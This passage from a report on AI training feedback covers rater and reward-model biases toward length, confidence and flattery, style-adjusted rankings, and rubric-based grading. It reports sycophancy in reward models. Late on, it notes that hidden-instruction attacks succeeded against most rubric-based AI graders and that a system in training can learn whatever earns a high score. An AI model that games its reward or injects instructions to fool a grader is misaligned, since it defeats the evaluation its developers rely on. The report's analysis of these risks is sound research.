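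None of the five models was equally accurate regardless of answer length. The oldest did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually picked the correct answer when it was the longer one. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, did worse when the correct answer was long.

All five models scored a wrong answer lower when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" than when it was stated flatly. Adding the phrase to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent.

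To test for flattery, the researchers used only questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models preferred the user's wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time, depending on the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar problem in public reward models, which on average scored agreement above correction for a significant share of prompts containing a misconception.

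Fein and colleagues found a fairly simple way to reduce reward models' biases related to length and expressions of doubt. They compared a model's internal activity on, for example, long and short versions of correct answers, took the average difference, and removed that component before the model calculated its score. This had little effect on accuracy in general tests. The method did not work for flattery. The researchers could not make the models agree less with users who were wrong without also making them agree less with users who were right, or causing other problems.

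These tests don't show where the biases came from. Raters may have favoured confident answers, or the correct answers in the training pairs may have sounded more confident, and the choices would look the same either way.

### Taking style out of the ranking

Instead of asking raters to ignore style, a developer can estimate its effect and subtract it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced this method to the site's ranking of AI models in 2024. The ranking used the Bradley–Terry formula, with one score for each AI model. They added a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

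P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + g × d)))

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, d is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and g is the effect of length, estimated from all the votes. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (d = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (d = 0.02).

Suppose model A always writes 600 tokens, model B always writes 200, and A wins 60 percent of the time. Without the extra term, A's score is 0.405 higher. The difference in length divided by the combined length is 400/800 = 0.5. If g, estimated from votes on other pairs of models, is 0.8, then length accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the 0.405, and the adjusted scores are almost equal. The actual method includes similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

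In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model, then asked people to compare the results. The longer answer won 72 percent of the votes that had a winner. NVIDIA's own version of the chatbot led the best of the agents' versions by 1,182 points to 1,161, but adjusting for style left them almost level, at 1,095 and 1,094.

The adjustment has the same weakness as the choices, because the formula includes only an average score for each model and no measure of how good each answer is. If a model's longer answers are also more complete, the formula attributes the extra votes to length and subtracts a real improvement. Li and colleagues acknowledged this risk. For instance, on a question that needs reasoning, writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and better.

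There is some evidence that length is often part of quality. In the French votes, a typical difference in length raised the odds of winning by 45 percent among shorter-than-average answers, but by only 6 percent among longer ones. Readers who wanted enough detail would vote this way, while a simple taste for length would probably affect both groups. In *RSI Arena*, the agents received the votes on their chatbots and three more days of training. The chatbot that improved most went from a typical answer of 61 tokens to one of 508. After adjustment for length, it moved from 207 points behind NVIDIA's version to 35 behind. Many of its earlier answers were probably just too short.

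Adjusted rankings have not proved to be a better guide to ability either. On 27 July 2026, the live Compar:IA ranking put GPT-5.3 in 47th place without the adjustment and first with it. Judging whether such a change is an improvement requires independent evidence of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for it by comparing the rankings in their own data with a broad index of test results for 38 models. The correlation with the index was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 for the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.635 for the fully adjusted ranking. Adjusting for formatting made no statistically reliable difference on any of the seven measures of ability they tried. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

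### Building better pairs

An experiment can answer questions that a statistical adjustment can't. If someone changes an answer's length or formatting but not its content, any change in the choices must come from the style. The test in which lawyers judged pairs with the lengths reversed was an attempt at this, but it was difficult to change only the length of an answer.

A simpler idea is to show raters only pairs of equal length. Raters then cannot react to a difference in length, but the reward model also gets no evidence about how length should affect a score. Adding a point for every hundred words would raise both scores in a pair equally and change none of the predicted choices. The reward model could therefore favour long answers, short answers or neither, and fit the raters' choices equally well.

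A developer who wants the reward model to ignore length therefore needs pairs in which the better answer is longer about half the time and shorter the other half. In the example with 100 pairs, that means 50 of each instead of 90 and 10. A rater who looks only at length would then score 50 percent on the known answers, the same as guessing. The developer would have to balance confidence, flattery and formatting in the same way, and would already need to know which answer in each pair was better. That is easy to determine in mathematics, but for an essay it requires the judgment that the comparisons were supposed to supply.

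### When a correction creates another problem

Removing one surface feature can make a system rely more on another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a widely used reward model and subtracted points for length. At the strongest setting, which subtracted 8 points for every 100 tokens, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

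The researchers suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers without hedges anyway. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who measured only accuracy and length would have thought the correction had worked.

Another correction looked successful only because of how its designers measured it. When all prompts were pooled, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in training, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original bias towards longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence that it had removed one bias without strengthening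 another.

Scoring answers against written criteria makes some of these problems easier to see, but it has biases of its own. Gaebler and colleagues turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used the 89 relevant to their tests. An AI model scored answers on each criterion and also used the constitution to rank the answers as a whole. The researchers then inferred each criterion's weight in the rankings. For one of the three AI models they tried, flattery had a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it.

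Because flattery was a separate criterion, the researchers could see its weight and change it to a penalty, and the systems they trained became less sensitive to the user's opinion. They could do this only for behaviour on their list of criteria, and systems can still learn to earn high scores through behaviour the list leaves out. The AI model that applies the criteria also makes mistakes, so a heavy penalty for flattery may favour answers whose flattery the model fails to recognise.

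### Deciding what should not count

Each of these corrections requires someone to name the features that should not affect the result, and the lists differ. The first adjusted Chatbot Arena ranking covered length, headings, lists and bold text. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. Li and colleagues admitted that what belongs on the list is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

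Experts can usually name what should not affect a choice more easily than everything that should. A lawyer who can't define good legal judgment can still say that headings and exclamation marks are not part of it. Asking an expert for comparisons and a short list of exclusions therefore demands much less than asking for a full set of rules. But people can exclude only the features they suspect. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher or lower scores to answers that resemble the writing of particular AI models, a bias they believe nobody had identified in this form before.

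People can also disagree about what belongs on the list. Many of the Chatbot Arena users who voted against refusals had asked for something sexual or harmful, and they preferred the answer that provided it. They were not distracted by formatting, but Movva and colleagues regarded their votes as unsafe and reversed up to 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the original votes was right on 8.9 percent of a standard set of safety questions, where guessing would score 25 percent. A model trained with 1,000 votes reversed was right on 46.2 percent, and its other abilities were no worse. This was probably an improvement, but the researchers had replaced the voters' judgment with their own.

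Correcting experts' comparisons for length, tone or formatting may also remove part of what the experts know. An editor who consistently chooses the shorter of two drafts may just like short drafts, or may have a good sense of what a writer should leave out. Adjusting for length would weaken both preferences, and an editor who can't explain the choice can't say which one it was.

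## Do labeling instructions and rubrics bring explicit criteria back?

Few of the people who have rated answers for AI developers were as free as that editor. Even if they didn't have to state any criteria themselves, someone else usually had. Most worked from written instructions about what makes an answer good, and some developers have since replaced the rater's choice with a rubric that an AI model applies.

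The more precisely instructions and rubrics specify how to judge, the more they undo the advantage of comparisons. An instruction to "choose the more helpful answer" leaves almost everything to the rater, while a list of thirty yes-or-no items leaves very little.

### What raters have been told

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave raters fewer explicit criteria than most studies do, largely letting them decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. They expected human feedback to help most with complex judgments that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". They chose raters who wrote well and had varied conversations with the AI system, guessing that these people would also have good judgment, and did not select for agreement with the researchers.

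Even these raters got plenty of guidance. Their written instructions were to ask whether an answer was a "thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help. The instruction page also listed common faults, such as invented facts, idle chatter and pretending to look something up, and included comments on sample replies to a question about introducing a new dog to a cat. It included the warning "Be very careful not to reward the AI for telling you something false!" The researchers also discussed difficult cases with their regular raters on Slack.

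The guidance on the page was to be very suspicious of web links because the system often made them up, but raters still often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Checking a link takes longer than reading an answer, so many raters probably didn't check.

OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT had more detailed instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", gave examples of each, and explained what to do when these qualities conflict. They told raters, "For most tasks, being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful." The exception resembles a rule from MYCIN. Raters should prefer the more helpful answer if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. Raters still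 have to decide what "much" and "slightly" mean. In borderline cases, they should ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

Those priorities applied to the final evaluation of the system. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to put helpfulness first when collecting the training data. Suppose one answer is very useful but contains a minor falsehood about a medicine, and the other is accurate but less useful. A conscientious rater could have chosen the useful answer for the training data and the accurate one in the evaluation without changing their mind about which was better. A reward model trained on such choices learns the developer's priorities along with the rater's judgment.

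Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, went further and wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a chatbot built at DeepMind. One rule is "Do not make statements which are threatening". Another forbids financial advice but allows answers to general questions about investment. In one task, raters each saw a single rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and reported whether they had succeeded. In another, raters picked the best of several replies. The team trained one kind of reward model on the preferences and another on the rule reports, and used both to train Sparrow. When people tried to make the trained system break a rule, it did so in 8 percent of conversations. Raters also preferred its replies to those of the untrained version.

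Some of Sparrow's rules covered faults that raters might not otherwise penalise, such as claiming to have a physical body. This is a good reason to use rules alongside preferences. But the raters didn't always agree on whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and Glaese and colleagues did not try to make the list of rules complete.

### From instructions to rubrics

In 2022, Anthropic also removed the human rater from part of the process with Constitutional AI, a method in which people write a set of principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that the principles express the designers' preferences, but that the model interprets them using what it has learned from a vast amount of human writing. A principle against harmful answers therefore doesn't need to define harm. The model may have learned from that writing much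 of what people know about harm but have never defined.

Researchers also adapted instructions for human raters into prompts for AI graders. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt telling an AI grader to consider a response carefully and "use your overall judgement", almost exactly the instruction Anthropic's page had given its raters. The prompt then lists questions, including "Does it aid in a dangerous or illegal act?"

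Since 2025, developers have increasingly written a separate rubric for each task. Suppose a parent asks an AI system what to do about a child's fever, and a doctor writes this rubric:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Lists the signs that need urgent care | 5 |
| Asks how old the child is | 3 |
| Is easy to follow | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −8 |

An AI grader decides which items apply, and the reward is their total points divided by the 10 available. A short, clear answer that lists the urgent signs gets 0.7. A fuller answer that also asks the child's age but recommends aspirin gets 0.2. A rater without medical training might well have preferred the fuller one. If both answers recommended aspirin, both would get low scores, but a rater comparing them would still pick one as better.

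Yang and colleagues describe preferences as a standard source of training rewards and rubrics as a more recent one. Nagl found that legal benchmarks and teaching tools have converged since 2025 on one design, in which an expert writes a rubric for each task and a language model checks the answer against it. Two Chinese legal benchmarks each contain more than 12,000 criteria written by experts.

### Why developers write criteria down

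One reason to use explicit criteria is to increase agreement between graders. According to Nagl, three examiners who graded Thai bar-exam answers had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.36, but 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit. Yes-or-no criteria produce the most agreement, partly because they discard information. Two examiners who would give an argument 6 and 9 out of 10 can both tick "adequate". Written criteria don't guarantee agreement, since examiners can read the same criterion differently.

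Another reason to use explicit criteria is that people affected by a judgment may want to check it. German law entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, though not to a justification for every point. Telling a candidate only that the examiner preferred the other script would not satisfy that requirement. With a rubric, a candidate can claim that the examiner overlooked an argument on page three, and someone else can check the claim.

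A rubric costs less per answer the more often a developer uses it. Each task in one of the Chinese benchmarks took about three hours of expert time, including the rubric, but a model can then grade any number of answers to it. Developers pay for each human judgment separately. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time in JudgmentBench at about $48,500, or roughly $16 for each of its 3,069 scores and comparisons. But a reward model trained on such judgments can score answers that no lawyer has read, which also spreads the cost, so rubrics are not always cheaper.

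Written criteria also give the developer control. If a company decides that its system should stop recommending particular products, it can add one line to a rubric. With comparisons, it would have to find or create pairs in which only one response recommends such a product and have raters choose between them, probably after adding the same line to their instructions.

### Whose judgment the choice expresses

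Whether written criteria get in the way depends on what raters are there to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that their choice settles the question, much as a vote does. Each role calls for different people and different checks:

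| What the rater does | Whom to recruit | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the designers' judgment | People who would choose as the designers do | Agreement with the designers and with other raters |
| Gives evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Agreement with other raters |
| Gives evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Neither kind of agreement |
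| Exercises authority | A random, representative group | Neither kind of agreement |

Coyne places InstructGPT in the first row. Its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". If that is the aim, detailed instructions don't undermine it, because nobody was trying to capture the raters' own judgment. The designers now have the problem of putting their standard into words for the raters, though they may convey it partly by example. Coyne mentions a 2019 project in which researchers gave raters written instructions and about 100 comparisons the researchers had made themselves.

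Comparisons can capture an expert's tacit knowledge only if the expert is there to supply evidence, and a check that suits the first row can screen that expert out. When OpenAI chose raters, it used a flexible cutoff of 75 percent agreement with its researchers. Suppose a developer used the same cutoff to recruit lawyers. Its researchers pick the better of two legal answers 70 percent of the time, a good lawyer does so 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They would both be right or both be wrong, and therefore agree, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 percent of the time. The cutoff would reject the lawyer but accept an applicant who shared all the researchers' mistakes.

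Bai and colleagues found a related problem when they had raters review one another's choices. Raters who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because their choices were harder. Coyne counts the project as evidence-gathering, but notes that discussing hard cases on Slack mixed the researchers' judgments with the raters'.

Vague instructions can also leave raters unsure what their role is. A rater told only that answers should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may apply company policy, personal opinion or a guess about what most people think. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by giving one group of raters clearer roles than another.

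Coyne's main recommendation is to assign different qualities to different people. Experts would judge whether a medication dose is right, a sample of the community would judge what is offensive, the designers would settle the tone, and a representative group would decide how the system handles political controversy. This makes sense for qualities that can be judged separately, but somebody has to name them and decide how much each one counts. The scheme also has no obvious place for an expert's overall sense that one answer is better, which was the attraction of comparisons.

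### When experts' own criteria make predictions worse

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that stated criteria can mislead. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals based on patents on six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. They later answered a questionnaire about their professional background, their criteria for each quality and their reasoning on some examples.

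The researchers then tried to make a language model score proposals as each expert had. They used model editing, which changes a small part of a model and leaves the rest mostly intact. One version used the expert's background, a second added the stated criteria, and a third also added the reasoning. A prediction counted as right only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

Adding the criteria lowered average accuracy from 29.4 to 26.3 percent. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. Adding the reasoning as well lowered the average to 24.3 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on a small number of each expert's scored proposals, without the criteria or reasoning, averaged 33.3 percent.

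Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts were using tacit knowledge that their criteria left out. But criteria that were merely incomplete should have helped a little or made no difference. Since accuracy fell, either the criteria were misleading or the model misused them. The experts described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising, as Compton and Jansen thought experts usually do. The model may also have misused the criteria, because LLaMA-3.1-8B was very small by current standards and researchers had developed model editing mainly for correcting facts. A much stronger model might have made good use of the same criteria.

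Most of the declines were also small. The test sets averaged about 49 proposals per expert, and the criteria lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for six of the seven experts. One expert's 13-point drop accounts for over 40 percent of the total decline. The result is a reason not to assume that an expert's stated criteria will improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that they usually reduce it.

### Reasons that change the judgment

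In Lin's study, the experts explained their scores after giving them, so the explanations could not affect the scores. Asking for reasons first can change the judgment. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked for *Consumer Reports*. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and the others answered unrelated questions. The average correlation between the students' ratings and the tasters' ranking was 0.55 for students who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did.

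Wilson and Schooler argued that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words, and then adjust their opinion to fit. A student can easily write that a jam is lumpy, even if the lumps barely affected how much they enjoyed it. In a 1993 experiment, Wilson and other colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. Unlike the jam result, this one doesn't depend on treating professional tasters as the correct standard.

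A related effect has held up in a large replication. Schooler reported in 1990 that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it. In 2014 more than twenty laboratories repeated the experiment, in which people watched a video of a bank robbery and later tried to pick the robber out of a line-up. People who described the robber just before seeing the line-up were about 16 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who had done an unrelated task. The difference was only about 4 points when people described him straight after the video and saw the line-up later.

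These experiments tested ordinary people on jams, posters and faces. Giving reasons may do less harm to the judgment of experts with a trained vocabulary, which the trained tasters presumably had. Developers could still easily reduce the risk by having raters choose first and explain afterwards, so that the explanation, even if it is a rationalisation, doesn't change the choice.

### The same criteria in different hands

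Good criteria are not enough if the grader lacks the expertise to apply them. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) report an example in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*. They had three AI models take the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment. The AI grader, GPT-4o, had the correct legal analysis and criteria from the official committee's own documents, but it gave high marks to judgments that the committee had failed.

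| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions, committee (out of 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (out of 30) | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Total, committee (out of 100) | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Total, GPT-4o (out of 100) | 88 | 90 | 85 |

The largest disagreement was over whether the drafts used "existing, necessary and applicable laws", an explicit criterion worth almost a third of the marks. The committee found provisions that did not exist or did not fit the case, and GPT-4o missed them. Applying the written criterion still took expertise, because the grader had to know which laws applied. Bloomfield had made a similar objection to induced rules, which also depend on someone assigning the right values to a case.

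The point scheme itself was also weak, because a draft could pass with no points for legal provisions. If GPT-4o had given all three drafts zero for legal provisions, as the committee did, they would still have scored between 57 and 62, above the pass mark of 50. In the official exam, a judgment with a cardinal error fails whatever its total, but the eight criteria that Karp and colleagues list for GPT-4o include no such rule.

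The study used only three drafts and a grader that was already old when the paper appeared. The committee also knew that AI models had written the drafts, although its members said the flaws were too obvious for this to matter. The result does not favour quick comparisons either, because even the committee at first thought the drafts looked like sound legal documents. One member said of GPT-4.1's draft that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

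A rubric can penalise good work too. Nagl gives an example where question A is worth four points and question B is worth six, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student makes a defensible argument that the answer to A is no. Scoring the student out of ten penalises a sound answer for omitting a step it didn't need, while scoring out of four gives full marks for less work. An examiner who reads the whole script can judge what the argument deserves, but the person writing the rubric has to foresee the case. German law forbids examiners from marking a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong, and Nagl found no study that had tested whether automatic graders respect this.

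### What criteria add

Several results nevertheless favour written criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), cited by Yang and colleagues, reported that systems trained with rubrics followed instructions better than those trained with a preference-based reward model. Rubrics should do well at this task because the user's request already contains much of the rubric. If someone asks for three sentences in French, a checklist can include the number of sentences and the language.

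Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics gave better training rewards in medicine and science than a single overall score from an AI model. This doesn't show that rubrics are better than experts' pairwise choices, because the comparison didn't include them.

Rubrics can also help AI graders agree with people. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with one another when applying a group of 34 criteria, according to Nagl. Nagl also reports that GPT-5 agreed more with human graders of German law exams when it was given a sample solution and the grading scheme. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its score rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The same additions lowered the agreement of GPT-5.1, a closely related model.

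A grader that follows written criteria may also be open to manipulation. In one study in Nagl's survey, 57 percent of attacks that hid instructions in an answer succeeded against rubric-based graders. This is especially dangerous in training, because a system can learn whatever earns a high score.

The lawyers in JudgmentBench did much worse with rubrics than with comparisons, but they applied their rubrics to one answer at a time. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) tested whether criteria work better when the grader applies them to a pair, using people's choices between two pieces of AI-written code, including visual programs such as web pages. An AI model that simply picked the better answer or called a tie matched people's verdicts 60.4 percent of the time. Existing methods that generated criteria and scored each answer separately did worse.

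The likely reason is that both answers often meet the same criterion. If two web pages both have a working search box, a yes-or-no item gives each of them a point, although one box may be much easier to use. Li and colleagues' system asks which answer meets the criterion better. It goes through these steps:

- A model writes criteria for the particular task and, for each one, chooses A, B, a tie or "insufficient evidence".
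- When a criterion produces a tie, the model tries to split it into one or two finer ones. "Easy to use" might become "easy to find the search box" and "results are easy to read".
- The model repeats each judgment with the answers in the opposite order and discards any criterion whose verdict doesn't hold up.
- A final model weighs the remaining verdicts and makes an overall choice, without a fixed formula.

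The full system matched people's verdicts 66.3 percent of the time, a gain of about 6 points. Li and colleagues attribute the gain partly to comparing the answers on each criterion and partly to written guidance about what people tend to prefer, which the simple grader did not have. The full system requires many more calls to the model. Still, the result suggests that some of the trouble with rubrics comes from scoring answers one at a time, and that a developer can use explicit criteria and comparisons together.

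### Criteria that come after the choices

People may also state their criteria better after judging some examples. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues described this in people checking the output of language models. These people needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them work out their criteria, and some criteria changed along the way. Someone who asks for "professional" customer emails may discover only at the tenth email that apologising twice sounds unprofessional. This is a milder form of the articulation problem, because the person can state the rule after seeing a case where it applies. A rubric written in advance and never revised is therefore likely to be poor.

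Other researchers have tried to extract the criteria automatically. According to Yang and colleagues, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) derive rubrics from pairwise comparisons while training a system, and Liu and colleagues (2025) use preference data to train a model that writes rubrics. Coyne mentions Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model turns people's choices into a list of principles.

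*CriterAlign* derives its guidance from a fifth of the data. An AI grader made its own choice in each pair and explained it, while another model looked at the human verdict and guessed the reason behind it. A third step compared the two sets of reasons over many examples and summarised what people cared about and what the grader tended to miss or overrate. This meant nobody had to write the criteria in advance, but the "human" reasons are a model's guesses because nobody asked the people for theirs.

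If an editor keeps choosing the shorter draft because of what the writer left out, a model might wrongly give the reason as "prefers brevity". The editor can read and reject this reason, unlike the numbers inside a reward model. Spotting a wrong reason is probably easier than supplying the right one, as it was for experts who named differences between cases. But the editor might also accept the reason because it sounds plausible. A better check is to make new pairs in which the shorter draft omits something important, and see which draft the editor chooses.
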